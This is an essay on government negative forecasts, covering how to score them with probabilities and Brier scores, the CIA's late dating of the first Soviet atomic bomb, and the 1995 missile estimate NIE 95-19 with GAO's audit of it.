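# Government forecasts that ruled out new weapons, computing and AI: how they failed and what the record implies

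## What counts as an official negative forecast, and how to score one

An official negative forecast is a statement by a government or its expert advisers that some development will not happen, or is very unlikely to happen, before a stated or implied date. In the 1950s, for example, the US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could not have a system for shooting down ballistic missiles by 1962. That forecast was right. *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (Smith, 1969) reports that the system around Moscow began to operate in 1968. Other negative forecasts failed. On 19 September 1962 the same agencies concluded that Soviet ballistic missiles in Cuba would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date", but on 14 October an American spy plane photographed them there.

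Governments make these forecasts because planners have to commit money and forces before they know what a rival will do. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office behind the Cuba estimate, considered two ways an analyst can avoid committing himself. He can only list the things the adversary might do, which gives a planner nothing to work with. Or he can assume the worst every time, until his readers either stop listening or get scared and choose a bad policy. Kent wanted a definite judgment, and for a new weapon that often means saying whether it will arrive by a certain date.

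A negative forecast is useful mostly because it lets a government wait. In the mid-1990s Washington was arguing over a national missile defence that would cost billions of dollars. US intelligence agencies prepared their 1995 missile estimate, NIE 95-19, specifically to support decisions on such defences, according to *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. If the estimate ruled out a threat for long enough, the government could delay the spending. The opposite of a mistaken "no" is a false alarm, a forecast that a development will come by a date when it does not, and it can waste the same billions. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) complain in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that the agencies are blamed for both errors, even when nobody could have predicted the outcome.

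Governments get these forecasts mainly from their own intelligence agencies and from committees of outside experts. A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the US agencies' most authoritative joint judgment on a subject. Analysts from every agency with relevant expertise contribute to it, and the agency heads either concur or record a dissent. NIEs usually cover what a foreign government has, wants or will do. Expert committees more often judge what science and engineering will allow, and they tend to publish their findings. The National Research Council, run by the US national academies, regularly convenes such committees. One of them, led by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, studied intelligence work itself in *Intelligence Analysis* (2011).

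The United States has less capacity to make long-term forecasts than it used to. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, the long-range forecasting arm of the council that produces NIEs. In its *Fact Sheet*, her office (ODNI) accuses the group of pushing a partisan agenda. The intelligence agencies' main public document, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), mostly covers the next year.

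### Event, actor, date, probability

Scoring a negative forecast requires knowing which event it ruled out, for which actor, by when, and with what probability. The 1950s judgment on Soviet missile defence is clear on all but the event. The actor is the Soviet Union, the horizon (the period the forecast covers) ends in 1962, and "could not" amounts to a probability of zero. Soviet engineers shot down a missile warhead in a test in March 1961, so the forecast would be wrong if "have" means a working prototype but right if it means a system on duty.

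The Cuba estimate gives no date, and three informed readers took three different forecasts from it. Abbot Smith reread the text and could not find a sentence saying even that the Soviets would "probably" hold back. Kent remembered the wording as "highly unlikely". Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir of the crisis that the agencies had ruled the missiles out "without reservation". Verbal probabilities are ambiguous in general. In an example that GAO took from a former senior estimator, a "small but significant" chance can mean one in a hundred to one person and one in five to another.

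Current US rules try to remove the ambiguity. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) directs analysts to address the "likelihood, timing, and nature" of an outcome, and ties seven verbal expressions to ranges of probability. "Almost no chance" means 1 to 5 percent and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. No expression covers 0 or 100 percent, so the scale has no place for a flat "will not." But a practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief, who had written and edited thousands of assessments, thought that only a tiny percentage of them had used the scale.

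A negative forecast is bolder when it covers more actors. Suppose a forecast covers eighteen countries, each with an independent 1 percent chance of getting the weapon within the horizon. The chance that at least one of them gets it is 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 17 percent. Predicting that no country will get the weapon is therefore much bolder than predicting that a particular country won't, and an analyst who is properly confident about each country can still be too confident about the whole list.

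Silence does not count as a negative forecast. The agencies issued no NIE on Hungary in the months before the Soviet invasion of 1956, so that case cannot be scored as a failed "no". Judgments about a government's intentions are hard to use. In June 1963, the agencies thought it "unlikely that the USSR contemplates an attempt to reintroduce strategic missiles" (*National Intelligence Estimate 85–63*, State Department). The missiles did not return, but we can infer little from that about what Moscow was contemplating. A forecast can also imply a "no" without stating it. When the agencies estimated in 1959 that a Soviet missile defence could first become operational between 1963 and 1966, they implied that it would not do so before 1963.

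Abbot Smith once tried to work out a batting average for all the NIEs since 1950 and gave up. The 1,200 to 1,500 estimates contained at least 25,000 separate judgments. Many concerned facts that never came to light, or what other countries would do if the United States took some step that it then never took. He thought most of the rest were too easy, so that even a score of 95 percent would be nothing to boast about. These are strong reasons not to count everything, but they apply less to a short list of consequential forecasts with dates attached. Smith himself resorted to such a list when he answered a senator's criticisms, though whoever draws one up can bias the result by choosing what goes on it.

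### Auditing the result and auditing the reasoning

An outcome audit checks whether the event happened within the horizon. A process audit checks whether the evidence and reasoning supported the forecast, whatever happened later. The practical difference is that a process audit need not wait. GAO examined the 1995 missile estimate within a year of its appearance, with fourteen years of its horizon still to run, and used five standards. The drafters of an NIE should:

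- put numbers on their certainty where feasible, and not overstate it;
- identify their key assumptions, the debatable premises on which the forecast depends;
- develop alternative futures, less likely scenarios that would change the forecast;
- allow dissent;
- admit what they do not know, where the gap could matter.

Process audits have since become routine. According to a research paper from the National Intelligence University, Congress passed a law in 2004, after the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, requiring that the agencies' products be evaluated for analytic tradecraft. Analysts are now often held accountable more for following procedure than for being right. The assumption, according to the National Research Council volume, is that accuracy will follow, but only an outcome audit can test this.

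Reasoning and result can come apart, which gives four combinations.

| | The "no" held | The event happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | Earned success | Bad luck: the evidence favoured "no" and the unlikely thing happened |
| **Unsound reasoning** | Good luck: a weak argument escaped exposure | Earned failure |

Comparing forecasts with outcomes is not enough to separate luck from merit, whether the forecasts were right or wrong. Abbot Smith admitted that a very few of the agencies' projections of Soviet weapon numbers had turned out exactly right, "thanks more to luck than wisdom", but lucky successes like these don't prompt inquiries.

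Auditors can also disagree about which row a forecast belongs in. Kent put the Cuba estimate among the unlucky ones. His analysts had no evidence of missiles when they finished it on 19 September. The CIA's inspector general later found that, of more than a thousand pieces of reporting from the six months before the photographs, eight could relate to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of those should have made anyone pause, but none had arrived by the time the estimate was finished. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and Kent considered Khrushchev's decision a blunder that no method could be expected to foresee.

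Michael Douglas Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, reviewed the same defence for the CIA's journal and found that the analysts had relied on a key assumption, apparently untested, that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro. They also seem not to have considered that Khrushchev might expect operational missiles to deter an American attack. Smith concedes that testing the assumption might not have changed the answer, but it could have led the drafters to state the assumption openly and qualify the forecast. On the evidence, the fairest verdict seems to be that the analysts had reason to lean towards "no", but less reason to be so confident than they thought.

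### Hindsight

A process auditor who arrives after the event knows the outcome and is therefore prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (CIA, 1999) describes experiments that measured this bias. In one, subjects read 150 words about the fighting between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Subjects who weren't told the result gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance, while those who read an added sentence saying the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Other groups were told of a Gurkha victory or a stalemate. Across six such experiments, with 547 subjects, believing that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled its apparent probability. Asking people to answer as if they did not know the result made little difference.

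If that average carries over to a commission of inquiry, its members will think an event that deserved a 15 percent chance beforehand had deserved 30 percent, and an analyst who called it unlikely will look careless. The bias also affects how forecasters remember their own estimates. In another study, 119 people estimated the chances of various results from President Nixon's trips to Peking and Moscow in 1972. When they tried to recall their estimates three to six months later, 84 percent remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to results they believed had happened. The subjects in these experiments were students. Heuer's small trial with intelligence analysts pointed the same way, though its results were not clear-cut.

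The CIA book offers one possible remedy, which is to ask whether the opposite outcome would have seemed predictable from the same information. If Khrushchev had not sent missiles to Cuba, few people would have looked for flaws in the September estimate.

An auditor who remembers exactly how uncertain things were may still mark a decision down because it ended badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested this by giving subjects descriptions of medical decisions and gambles that included the result and all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Subjects rated the same decision higher when it turned out well, and a preregistered replication with 692 participants, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), found the same effect. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, report that outcome bias and hindsight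 bias operate independently, so correcting one may not correct the other.

### Putting a number on it

Writing down a probability in advance helps because nobody has to reconstruct it from memory, but testing it takes more than one forecast. As Friedman (2025) points out in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a general who gives himself a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and loses may have judged badly or been unlucky. A better test is to gather all the occasions on which generals said 70 percent and see whether they won about 70 percent of the time. Calibration is this match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur.

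The usual score for a single forecast comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its common form it is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability that the event will happen, and the outcome is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice these figures.

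| Confidence in "no" | p | Score if the "no" holds | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 95 percent | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 90 percent | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50 percent | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose an analyst privately gives an event a 10 percent chance. If she reports 10 percent, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. If she rounds down to "it will not happen", she scores 0 nine times in ten and 1 the other time, for an expected score of 0.10. Rounding down gives her a slightly worse score on average, although it gives her a better one most of the time.

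A low score needs to be compared with a baseline because, as Abbot Smith pointed out, anyone can score well on easy questions. Brier compared ten real forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19 on his scale, with the 0.42 that a forecaster of no skill would have scored by announcing the actual frequency of rain, 30 percent, every time. If hardly any country ever builds a particular weapon, a forecaster who says "no" about every country every year would score very well but give no warning of the few that do build it.

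Suppose an agency makes 20 independent negative forecasts, each at 95 percent confidence, and is perfectly calibrated. It should expect one failure, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Even three or more failures, which would occur about 7.5 percent of the time, would not prove incompetence. Critics usually pick out a single failure, which is little evidence about the forecaster. A record with few failures is also weak evidence of good calibration, because an agency whose "95 percent" forecasts really fail one time in five would still have two or fewer failures in 20 about 21 percent of the time.

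This result depends on the forecasts being independent. If all 20 rest on one key assumption, for example that no country will sell a certain missile, they can all be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, the agency has a 95 percent chance of no failures and a 5 percent chance of 20 failures, and the whole list provides about as much evidence as a single forecast.

A forecaster who says "will not" leaves no room for failure, unlike one who says 95 percent, so a single counterexample shows his claim of certainty to be false, however many of his other forecasts held. The Brier score differs little between the two. If one forecast in 20 fails, it averages 0.0475 for the forecaster who said 95 percent each time and 0.05 for the one who claimed certainty. The main alternative, the logarithmic score, bases the penalty on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened,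 so the penalty for a failed certainty is infinite.

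## The Soviet atomic bomb: judging a rival by one's own history

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Five days earlier, the CIA had circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Almost every forecast American officials had received since testing their own bomb in July 1945 overestimated how long their monopoly would last. Several forecasts relied on the same key assumption, that the Soviets would be short of uranium, so an error in that assumption was likely to make them all wrong.

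### More precise and less accurate

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates was responsible for estimating when the Soviets would have a bomb. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces its forecasts from the first, a single paragraph in an October 1946 paper on Soviet weapons in general. The office gave a range of 1950 to 1953 and warned that looking so far ahead was "at best educated guesswork". Over the next three years it settled on the later end of that range.

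| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Some time from 1950 to 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The middle of the 1946 range falls a little over two years after the actual test, and mid-1953 falls almost four years after it. In Steury's words, the projections had become "more precise but less accurate". Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified documents, points out that the office repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September. By then an American weather plane had already collected radioactive debris from the test, which President Truman announced on 23 September.

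The CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee in October that the error was only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date forecast. The committee's chairman then read out the most probable date, mid-1953. An internal CIA memorandum from the same month, *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949), also compared the test date only with mid-1950.

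That comparison makes the miss look smaller, but the strongest claims in the forecasts were about the earliest possible date. In December 1947 the CIA thought it "almost certain" that the Soviets could not produce a bomb before 1951. If "almost certain" meant then what it means in today's official scale, the forecast gets a Brier score between 0.90 and 0.98, close to the worst possible. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to Truman, went further and ruled out 1949 entirely, giving mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a bomb was even "remotely possible".

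Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee did better, forecasting in July 1948 a Soviet bomb by January 1951, though it too based its estimate mainly on the shortage of uranium.

### How the CIA got its dates

An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium as its explosive material. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but a nuclear reactor can make it from ordinary uranium. The CIA's analysts, many of them physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project (the wartime American bomb programme), correctly expected the Soviets to use plutonium.

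The analysts could see very little of the Soviet work. By March 1948, according to CIA field reports, nothing of scientific value was reaching the West from Soviet sources. The analysts therefore filled the gaps with the experience of the United States, Britain and Canada, as the 1948 memorandum to Truman stated. *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, a memoir by Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, describes an engineer's method of finding the least time a job could take and then estimating how far it will slip. Applied to the Soviet bomb, the method had three steps.

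1. Take the American timeline. The first reactor started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and the first bomb exploded on 16 July 1945, a little over 31 months later.
2. Find the Soviet position on it. In June 1947 the analysts judged that the Soviets had made enough uranium metal for only a very small pilot reactor, like the one in Chicago. Adding 31 months gives January 1950, which is the date their report called "the absolute lower limit".
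3. Allow for delay. The Soviets had poor ore and a Western embargo on equipment, so they would probably fall well behind the American pace.

The analysts got the earliest date wrong because they misdated the start of the first Soviet reactor, not because they used the American timeline. Steury instead blames the first step, saying that American experience "did not offer a valid timeline". The analysts had placed the reactor's start in mid- to late 1947, but Lowenhaupt later learned that it had started up on Christmas Day 1946. The Soviet bomb followed 32 months later, so the two programmes took almost exactly the same time from reactor to bomb. With the right start date, the same calculation would have given early August 1949. The American timeline may have fitted this one case by coincidence, particularly since the Soviets had handicaps and advantages that the Americans had lacked.

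The third step did much more damage, adding about three years. The analysts had some reason for it. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, which is at least half uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore with as little as 1 or 2 percent. An Anglo-American body, the Combined Development Trust, had taken control of most of the world's known supply, chiefly from the Belgian Congo, and from April 1946 Western governments restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium. In March 1948 the analysts assumed these controls were working and concluded that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity.

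A uranium shortage, though, limits how many bombs a country can make much more than it delays the first one. Lowenhaupt reports the analysts' estimate that two reactors of the American type would need about 200 tons of uranium to load and 500 tons a year to run, so one would need about 100 tons and 250 tons a year. In June 1947 the analysts estimated that the Soviets already had 514 tons of uranium oxide, enough to load one reactor and run it for about a year. They assumed that each ton of uranium would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium, so that year would produce at least 50 kilograms, compared with the roughly 6 kilograms used in the Nagasaki bomb.

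The CIA's revisions fit this reading. By July 1948 its analysts had decided that their figures for Soviet uranium reserves were too low. They raised their estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could build by 1955, but did not change their forecast date for the first one.

### The calcium from Bitterfeld

In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, came forward in Berlin to report that the plant had started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. By mid-January Western intelligence knew that the full order was 30 tons a month and that the Soviets wanted the calcium distilled to make it purer.

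Calcium can turn uranium compounds into uranium metal, the fuel for a reactor. The calcium has to be extremely pure because traces of boron and some other elements absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. No other customer wanted calcium this pure in such large amounts. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of a less pure grade for radio tubes, and American firms made only 3 to 5 tons a year for all non-atomic purposes. Thirty tons of calcium a month was enough to make about 60 tons of uranium metal.

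The evidence improved further in July 1947, when an informant with access to the plant's records supplied papers for three railway cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow. Western intelligence already knew that a German team under the chemist Nikolaus Riehl was making uranium metal there. By the end of the year, an American laboratory had tested samples of the distilled calcium and found it pure enough for atomic use.

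In their report of June 1947 the analysts inferred from the calcium that the Soviets were building two large plutonium reactors. They estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves, which would run out in under four years at 60 tons a month. They concluded that the ore could not support such a project, and added that the programme was "not proceeding well". Lowenhaupt calls this hubris. Nobody had considered that the Soviets might be planning sensibly and that the American estimate of their uranium might be too low.

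The two measures still conflicted two years later. By mid-1949 the Soviets had received 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough for 1,500 tons of uranium metal. The ore estimate gave 850 tons as the probable figure and 1,320 as the possible one. The analysts chose the ore estimate and assumed a single reactor.

Burr writes that the CIA's estimators "failed to consider" the calcium, which seems too strong. Lowenhaupt remembers his group using the calcium figures in the estimates of 1948 and 1949 as fast as it could work them out. The analysts knew about both measures but treated the ore estimate as fixed. That estimate came from prewar geological surveys and looked like hard science, whereas the calcium reports came from informants, and Steury suggests that people with scientific training may have been uneasy with such sources. By 1947, however, the calcium evidence was better. Shipping papers,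 chemical tests and wartime aerial photographs of the plant supported it, while the surveys missed usable deposits in the Ural Mountains that the Soviets were already mining by 1946.

Even if the analysts had believed the calcium figures, they would not have got the right date from them alone, because the tonnage showed the programme's size but not its progress. The purity requirements were the better clue to timing. The Soviets sent Bitterfeld specifications based only on theory in November 1946, then more realistic ones in February 1947. Lowenhaupt learned much later that the specifications had changed because the Soviets had a working reactor by then. At the time, the analysts attributed the change to measurements on a small mock-up, so they dated the reactor about six months too late.

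The same specifications also hinted at the type of reactor. A plutonium reactor running on natural uranium needs a material to slow its neutrons, usually graphite or heavy water, and the graphite type requires purer fuel. The calcium was pure enough to make fuel for a graphite reactor. But in a covering note to the July 1949 estimate, a State Department official focused on heavy water, because there was definite proof of a large Soviet programme to produce it and not even a rumour of suitable graphite. The official reasoned that the Soviets could not have a bomb before mid-1951 if they were relying on heavy water alone, but added that a graphite reactor "cannot however be dismissed". The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* records that the reactor that supplied the first bomb used graphite.

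### What the Soviets got from others

The analysts did count foreign ore, but they gave much less weight to foreign knowledge. According to the same covering note, the Soviets were obtaining 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year. More than four-fifths of that estimated supply, 470 to 700 tons, came from outside the Soviet Union, mostly from Saxony and Czechoslovakia.

German scientists were the most visible source of outside help for the Soviet atomic program. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes how American and British intelligence tracked them, largely by intercepting their letters home. By the end of 1945 the Soviets had recruited well over a hundred German technicians for atomic work, grouped around a few good scientists. After the 1949 test, the Soviets gave one of the Germans, Riehl, a Stalin Prize. American analysts knew a good deal about the Germans but judged that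 the Soviets' lack of rich ore cancelled out any help they gave.

The CIA also underestimated what the Soviets had gained from espionage. Burr estimates that spying on the American programme saved them a year or two. As late as July 1950, months after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied on the Manhattan Project, the CIA still did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything from it. At the hearing in October 1949, a senator had already asked why the Soviets should "stumble on to the very best way" without some help, and Hillenkoetter had replied by praising Soviet science.

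If spying saved the Soviets a year or two, without it they would have tested their bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. The British forecast of January 1951 falls inside that period, so it may have been wrong mainly because the Soviets had spies. The CIA's forecast of mid-1953 would still have been about two or three years late.

The Soviets also had access to American information and equipment. The US government had published an official account of its atomic project in 1945. Soviet buyers in New York acquired about three million dollars' worth of goods, apparently for the Soviet atomic programme, including the machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium waste. Lowenhaupt doubted that anyone could tell how much the export controls had slowed the Soviets, if at all.

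Finally, the Soviets knew that a bomb would work. Without that assurance, the Americans had built enormous plants for separating uranium as well as reactors for making plutonium. A country that came second could choose one route and put all its effort into it. The forecasters may have left out this advantage because it is hard to measure in months, but leaving it out had the same effect as assuming it would save the Soviets no time.

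### General Groves and the physicists

Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects three forecasts that General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, made in the autumn of 1945. In September he told the War Department that the Soviets would need three years for the science and five for the industrial problems if they made a major effort, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need 5 to 20 years. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy, and "more likely the latter".

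Groves had consulted the companies that built his factories. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes a June 1945 meeting at which their executives predicted that the Soviets would have great difficulty building their own. James Rafferty of Union Carbide thought they would take at least ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant, which separates uranium-235 by forcing uranium gas through millions of delicate barriers. Walter Carpenter of DuPont, which had built the plutonium works at Hanford, said a plant like Hanford would take them "at least four or five years", assuming they had the basic plans.

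Only Carpenter's answer concerned the kind of plant the Soviets needed for their first bomb, and his estimate was close. After the test, the CIA concluded that a Soviet production reactor must have been running since about October 1948, a little over three years after he spoke. Yet in June 1948 Groves told readers of the Saturday Evening Post that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints at the end of the war. He wrote that the blueprints for the Oak Ridge uranium plants alone would weigh more than 230 tons.

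Houghton attributes Groves's error to mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do things as one's own country did them. But the CIA's 31-month calculation also relied on mirror-imaging, and it came close. Groves's mistake was more specific: he assumed a bomb required everything the Americans had built, when the Soviets needed only part of it to make their first bomb.

Physicists outside the government mostly gave shorter estimates. Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might need six years, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years in a 1946 publication. Both forecasts pointed to 1951. Many of the project's scientists had known the leading Soviet physicists before the war and thought them as able as their own colleagues. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was an exception. He wrote in 1948 that the Soviets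 would not have one "for a long time to come", and later admitted that this was "a bad guess".

Gordin notes that people with more secret information tended to give longer estimates, which were further from the truth. He attributes this partly to a misleading figure about uranium. Groves knew that the Combined Development Trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known supply, but most outsiders did not, because the figure was highly classified. It was misleading because it covered only known uranium, and hardly anyone had looked for the metal before the war, when it had few uses.

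But Gordin does not think the physicists had reasoned better. The obstacles Groves listed, including the uranium shortage, ruined industry and the needs of civilians, were what most slowed the Soviets. According to TIME, a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, argued that the Soviets were already well advanced in 1945 and that the Americans should perhaps have been surprised "that it took them so long". Scarce uranium partly explains the delay. Any time the Soviets lost to it was probably lost mostly before their first reactor started, since they kept to the American pace after that. Groves had failed to allow for Stalin, who could take factories from occupied countries and starve the civilian economy to get a bomb. Figures for Soviet industry would not have shown how far he was willing to go.

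### Five years from when, and until what?

Throughout the American monopoly, many people estimated that the Soviet Union would need five years to build an atomic bomb. Gordin complains that the predicted date kept moving, because people who said five years in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. The CIA's September 1948 forecast gave mid-1950 as the earliest date, five years after the first American bombs, and mid-1953 as the most probable, five years after the forecast itself.

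The Soviets had started a reactor and ordered calcium by the trainload, so a forecaster who was learning from events should have been shortening the estimated time to a Soviet bomb. Moving the expected date back by about a year, every year, makes sense if a programme is making no progress.

The forecasters also meant different things by "having the bomb", such as understanding how to build one, running a reactor, testing a device, holding a stockpile or being able to hit an American city. Most did not specify which they meant, so forecasters who agreed on a date could be predicting different events. This ambiguity could also conceal institutional interests. The Air Force, which would deliver America's own atomic bombs, favoured an early Soviet date, while the Navy, which had reason to fear becoming obsolete, favoured a late one.

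The CIA's wording shifted in this way. In 1946 it forecast a bomb developed "to the stage of production" between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948 it forecast the completion of a first bomb, and by September it was forecasting the explosion of one. Burr reports that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity in 1953. If "the stage of production" meant regular manufacture, the 1946 forecast was right, but the later ones were wrong on any reading.

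### Could anyone have done better?

In his later book, *The Nuclear Spies*, Houghton blames the failure on organisation. Groves had run atomic intelligence from one office during the war, and the government broke it up afterwards. Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, in *Book Review Roundtable*, find this explanation unconvincing. Two of the reviewers, Nancy Gallagher and Joshua Rovner, blame officials for shutting scientists out after the war. That cannot be quite right, since the CIA's own atomic analysts were physicists and engineers. They may have lacked colleagues who knew the Soviet scientists and would have argued with Groves. Senior officials may also have given them too little attention. Their office produced about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb.

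A third reviewer, Timothy McDonnell, points to the lack of access to Soviet scientists. The Allies had to invade Germany and question its scientists before they were sure it was not building a bomb. Nobody could do that in the Soviet Union, where the CIA had no agents.

American officials later did better with China. As Gordin mentions, they announced the Chinese test of October 1964, at Lop Nur, a few weeks in advance. That was impressive, but a government can give such a late warning by spotting preparations at a test site. The analysts of the 1940s had the harder problem of predicting the year of the first Soviet test while the factories were still being built.

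Poor access explains why the CIA did not know when the Soviets would have a bomb, but not why its forecasts became more definite. An analyst who cannot see a programme has good reason to give a wide range of dates, as the CIA did at first, in 1946. By 1948 it had found that its uranium figures were too low, and it still could not determine how far the Soviets had got. It told Truman so in the same memorandum that gave mid-1953 as the forecast date.

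## The 1995 missile estimate and its reviewers

In November 1995, while Congress was arguing over a national missile defence, the US intelligence agencies issued *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (CIA, 1995), the estimate known as NIE 95-19. Its main judgment was that no country apart from the major declared nuclear powers would "develop or otherwise acquire" a ballistic missile able to threaten the contiguous 48 states or Canada in the next 15 years. The CIA released the text, with deletions, in May 2024.

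This forecast is much easier to score than the one about Cuba because the event, the actors and the date are all clear, and because the drafters wrote "will", which amounts to a probability of zero for any new missile power. They also made the forecast harder to get right by adding "otherwise acquire" to "develop", since it would then be wrong if a country built a missile itself, bought one, stole one or got one in any other way.

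The estimate's horizon was a compromise. John McLaughlin, who supervised estimates at the National Intelligence Council, explained the choice at a hearing in December 1996, published as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Analysis of the Long Range Missile Threat to the United States* (1997). He said that twenty years had seemed too speculative and that five or ten would have been of too little use to the officials who buy weapons. The horizon therefore depended as much on those officials' needs as on how far ahead the analysts could see. A 1993 NIE had warned that the agencies' projections were especially uncertain beyond ten years.

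### A broad claim and a narrow analysis

The drafters' central table covers only indigenous development, in which a country builds missiles with its own people, industry and designs. It rates 18 countries on their technical capability, economic resources and motivation to build an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which has a range above 5,500 km. India, Israel and Japan could have built one within five years, but the analysts thought these countries did not want to. The analysts considered six countries potentially hostile and thought North Korea, Iran and Iraq were the most capable of the six.

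The analysts considered foreign help. They thought a country might need ten years or more to develop its own guidance system, but that a determined one could buy one abroad within five. They also judged that Iraq would need at least 15 years to build an ICBM even with substantial assistance. Their conclusions about other countries were narrower. They were confident that Syria could not develop an ICBM "indigenously", and that Iran's industry was too weak to do so "without substantial foreign assistance". But they also reported that North Korea, Russia and China were giving Iran substantial assistance with shorter-range missiles.

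The drafters twice called foreign assistance "a wild card" that could let a country solve hard problems relatively quickly, and they admitted that it made timelines harder to predict. That was a good reason to be less sure of the 15-year forecast, but they did not soften their main judgment.

The 1995 estimate ruled out the purchase of an ICBM on two key assumptions: that no country with ICBMs would sell them, and that the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) would continue to restrict the missile trade significantly. The MTCR is a voluntary arrangement among governments to apply common limits to missile exports. The estimate argued that selling an ICBM would flout the MTCR and that a seller would worry about the missile being used against it.

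Both assumptions were plausible in 1995, but the drafters' own evidence gave reasons to doubt they would hold for 15 years. China had promised to follow the MTCR but was still exporting technologies useful for missiles. The Russian government might not be able to stop its aerospace companies from selling abroad. The drafters also accepted that export controls could not stop engineers from passing on what they knew.

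The drafters also considered whether a country could buy a space rocket and turn it into an ICBM. They thought this would be about as difficult as building an ICBM, because the buyer would have to fit an unfamiliar rocket with new guidance and a re-entry vehicle, which protects the warhead on its way down. Russia and Ukraine, the likely suppliers, had said they would keep ownership of any rockets they launched from other countries.

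The drafters were less certain in the body of the estimate than in its main judgment. In the closing section they called the likelihood of any Third World country developing an ICBM by 2010 "low". They also described how North Korea might have a missile with a range of 8,000 to 10,000 km "as early as 2010", enough to reach part of the contiguous United States. This would require a more aggressive programme than they thought likely, progressing "faster than we think is possible", but they added that substantial foreign help would make that pace more likely.

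Politicians broadened the forecast further when they used it. In December 1995 President Clinton vetoed a defence bill that required a missile defence for all 50 states by 2003, saying that the intelligence agencies did not foresee a long-range missile threat in the coming decade. But the estimate's main judgment covered only the 48 contiguous states. The analysts thought that North Korea's Taepo Dong 2, then in development, could reach parts of Alaska and the far western end of the Hawaiian chain, and some thought it could be operational by 2000. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told the Senate committee that if Clinton had relied on the estimate for his veto, he had made "a serious error".

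### GAO: too certain

GAO compared NIE 95-19 with two NIEs from 1993 that dealt partly with missiles. Its auditors worked from the documents because the CIA director refused them access to the officials responsible. The auditors found that the 1995 estimate met two of their five standards.

| Standard | NIE 95-19 | The two 1993 NIEs |
|---|---|---|
| Put numbers on certainty where feasible, and do not overstate it | Not met: almost no numbers, and a main judgment worded as 100 percent certain | One key judgment in one NIE had a number |
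| Identify key assumptions | Not met | Mostly not met |
| Develop alternative futures | Not met | Met by both |
| Allow dissent | Met: 12 dissents | Met: 23 dissents in one, 2 in the other |
| Admit important gaps in knowledge | Met | Met by both |

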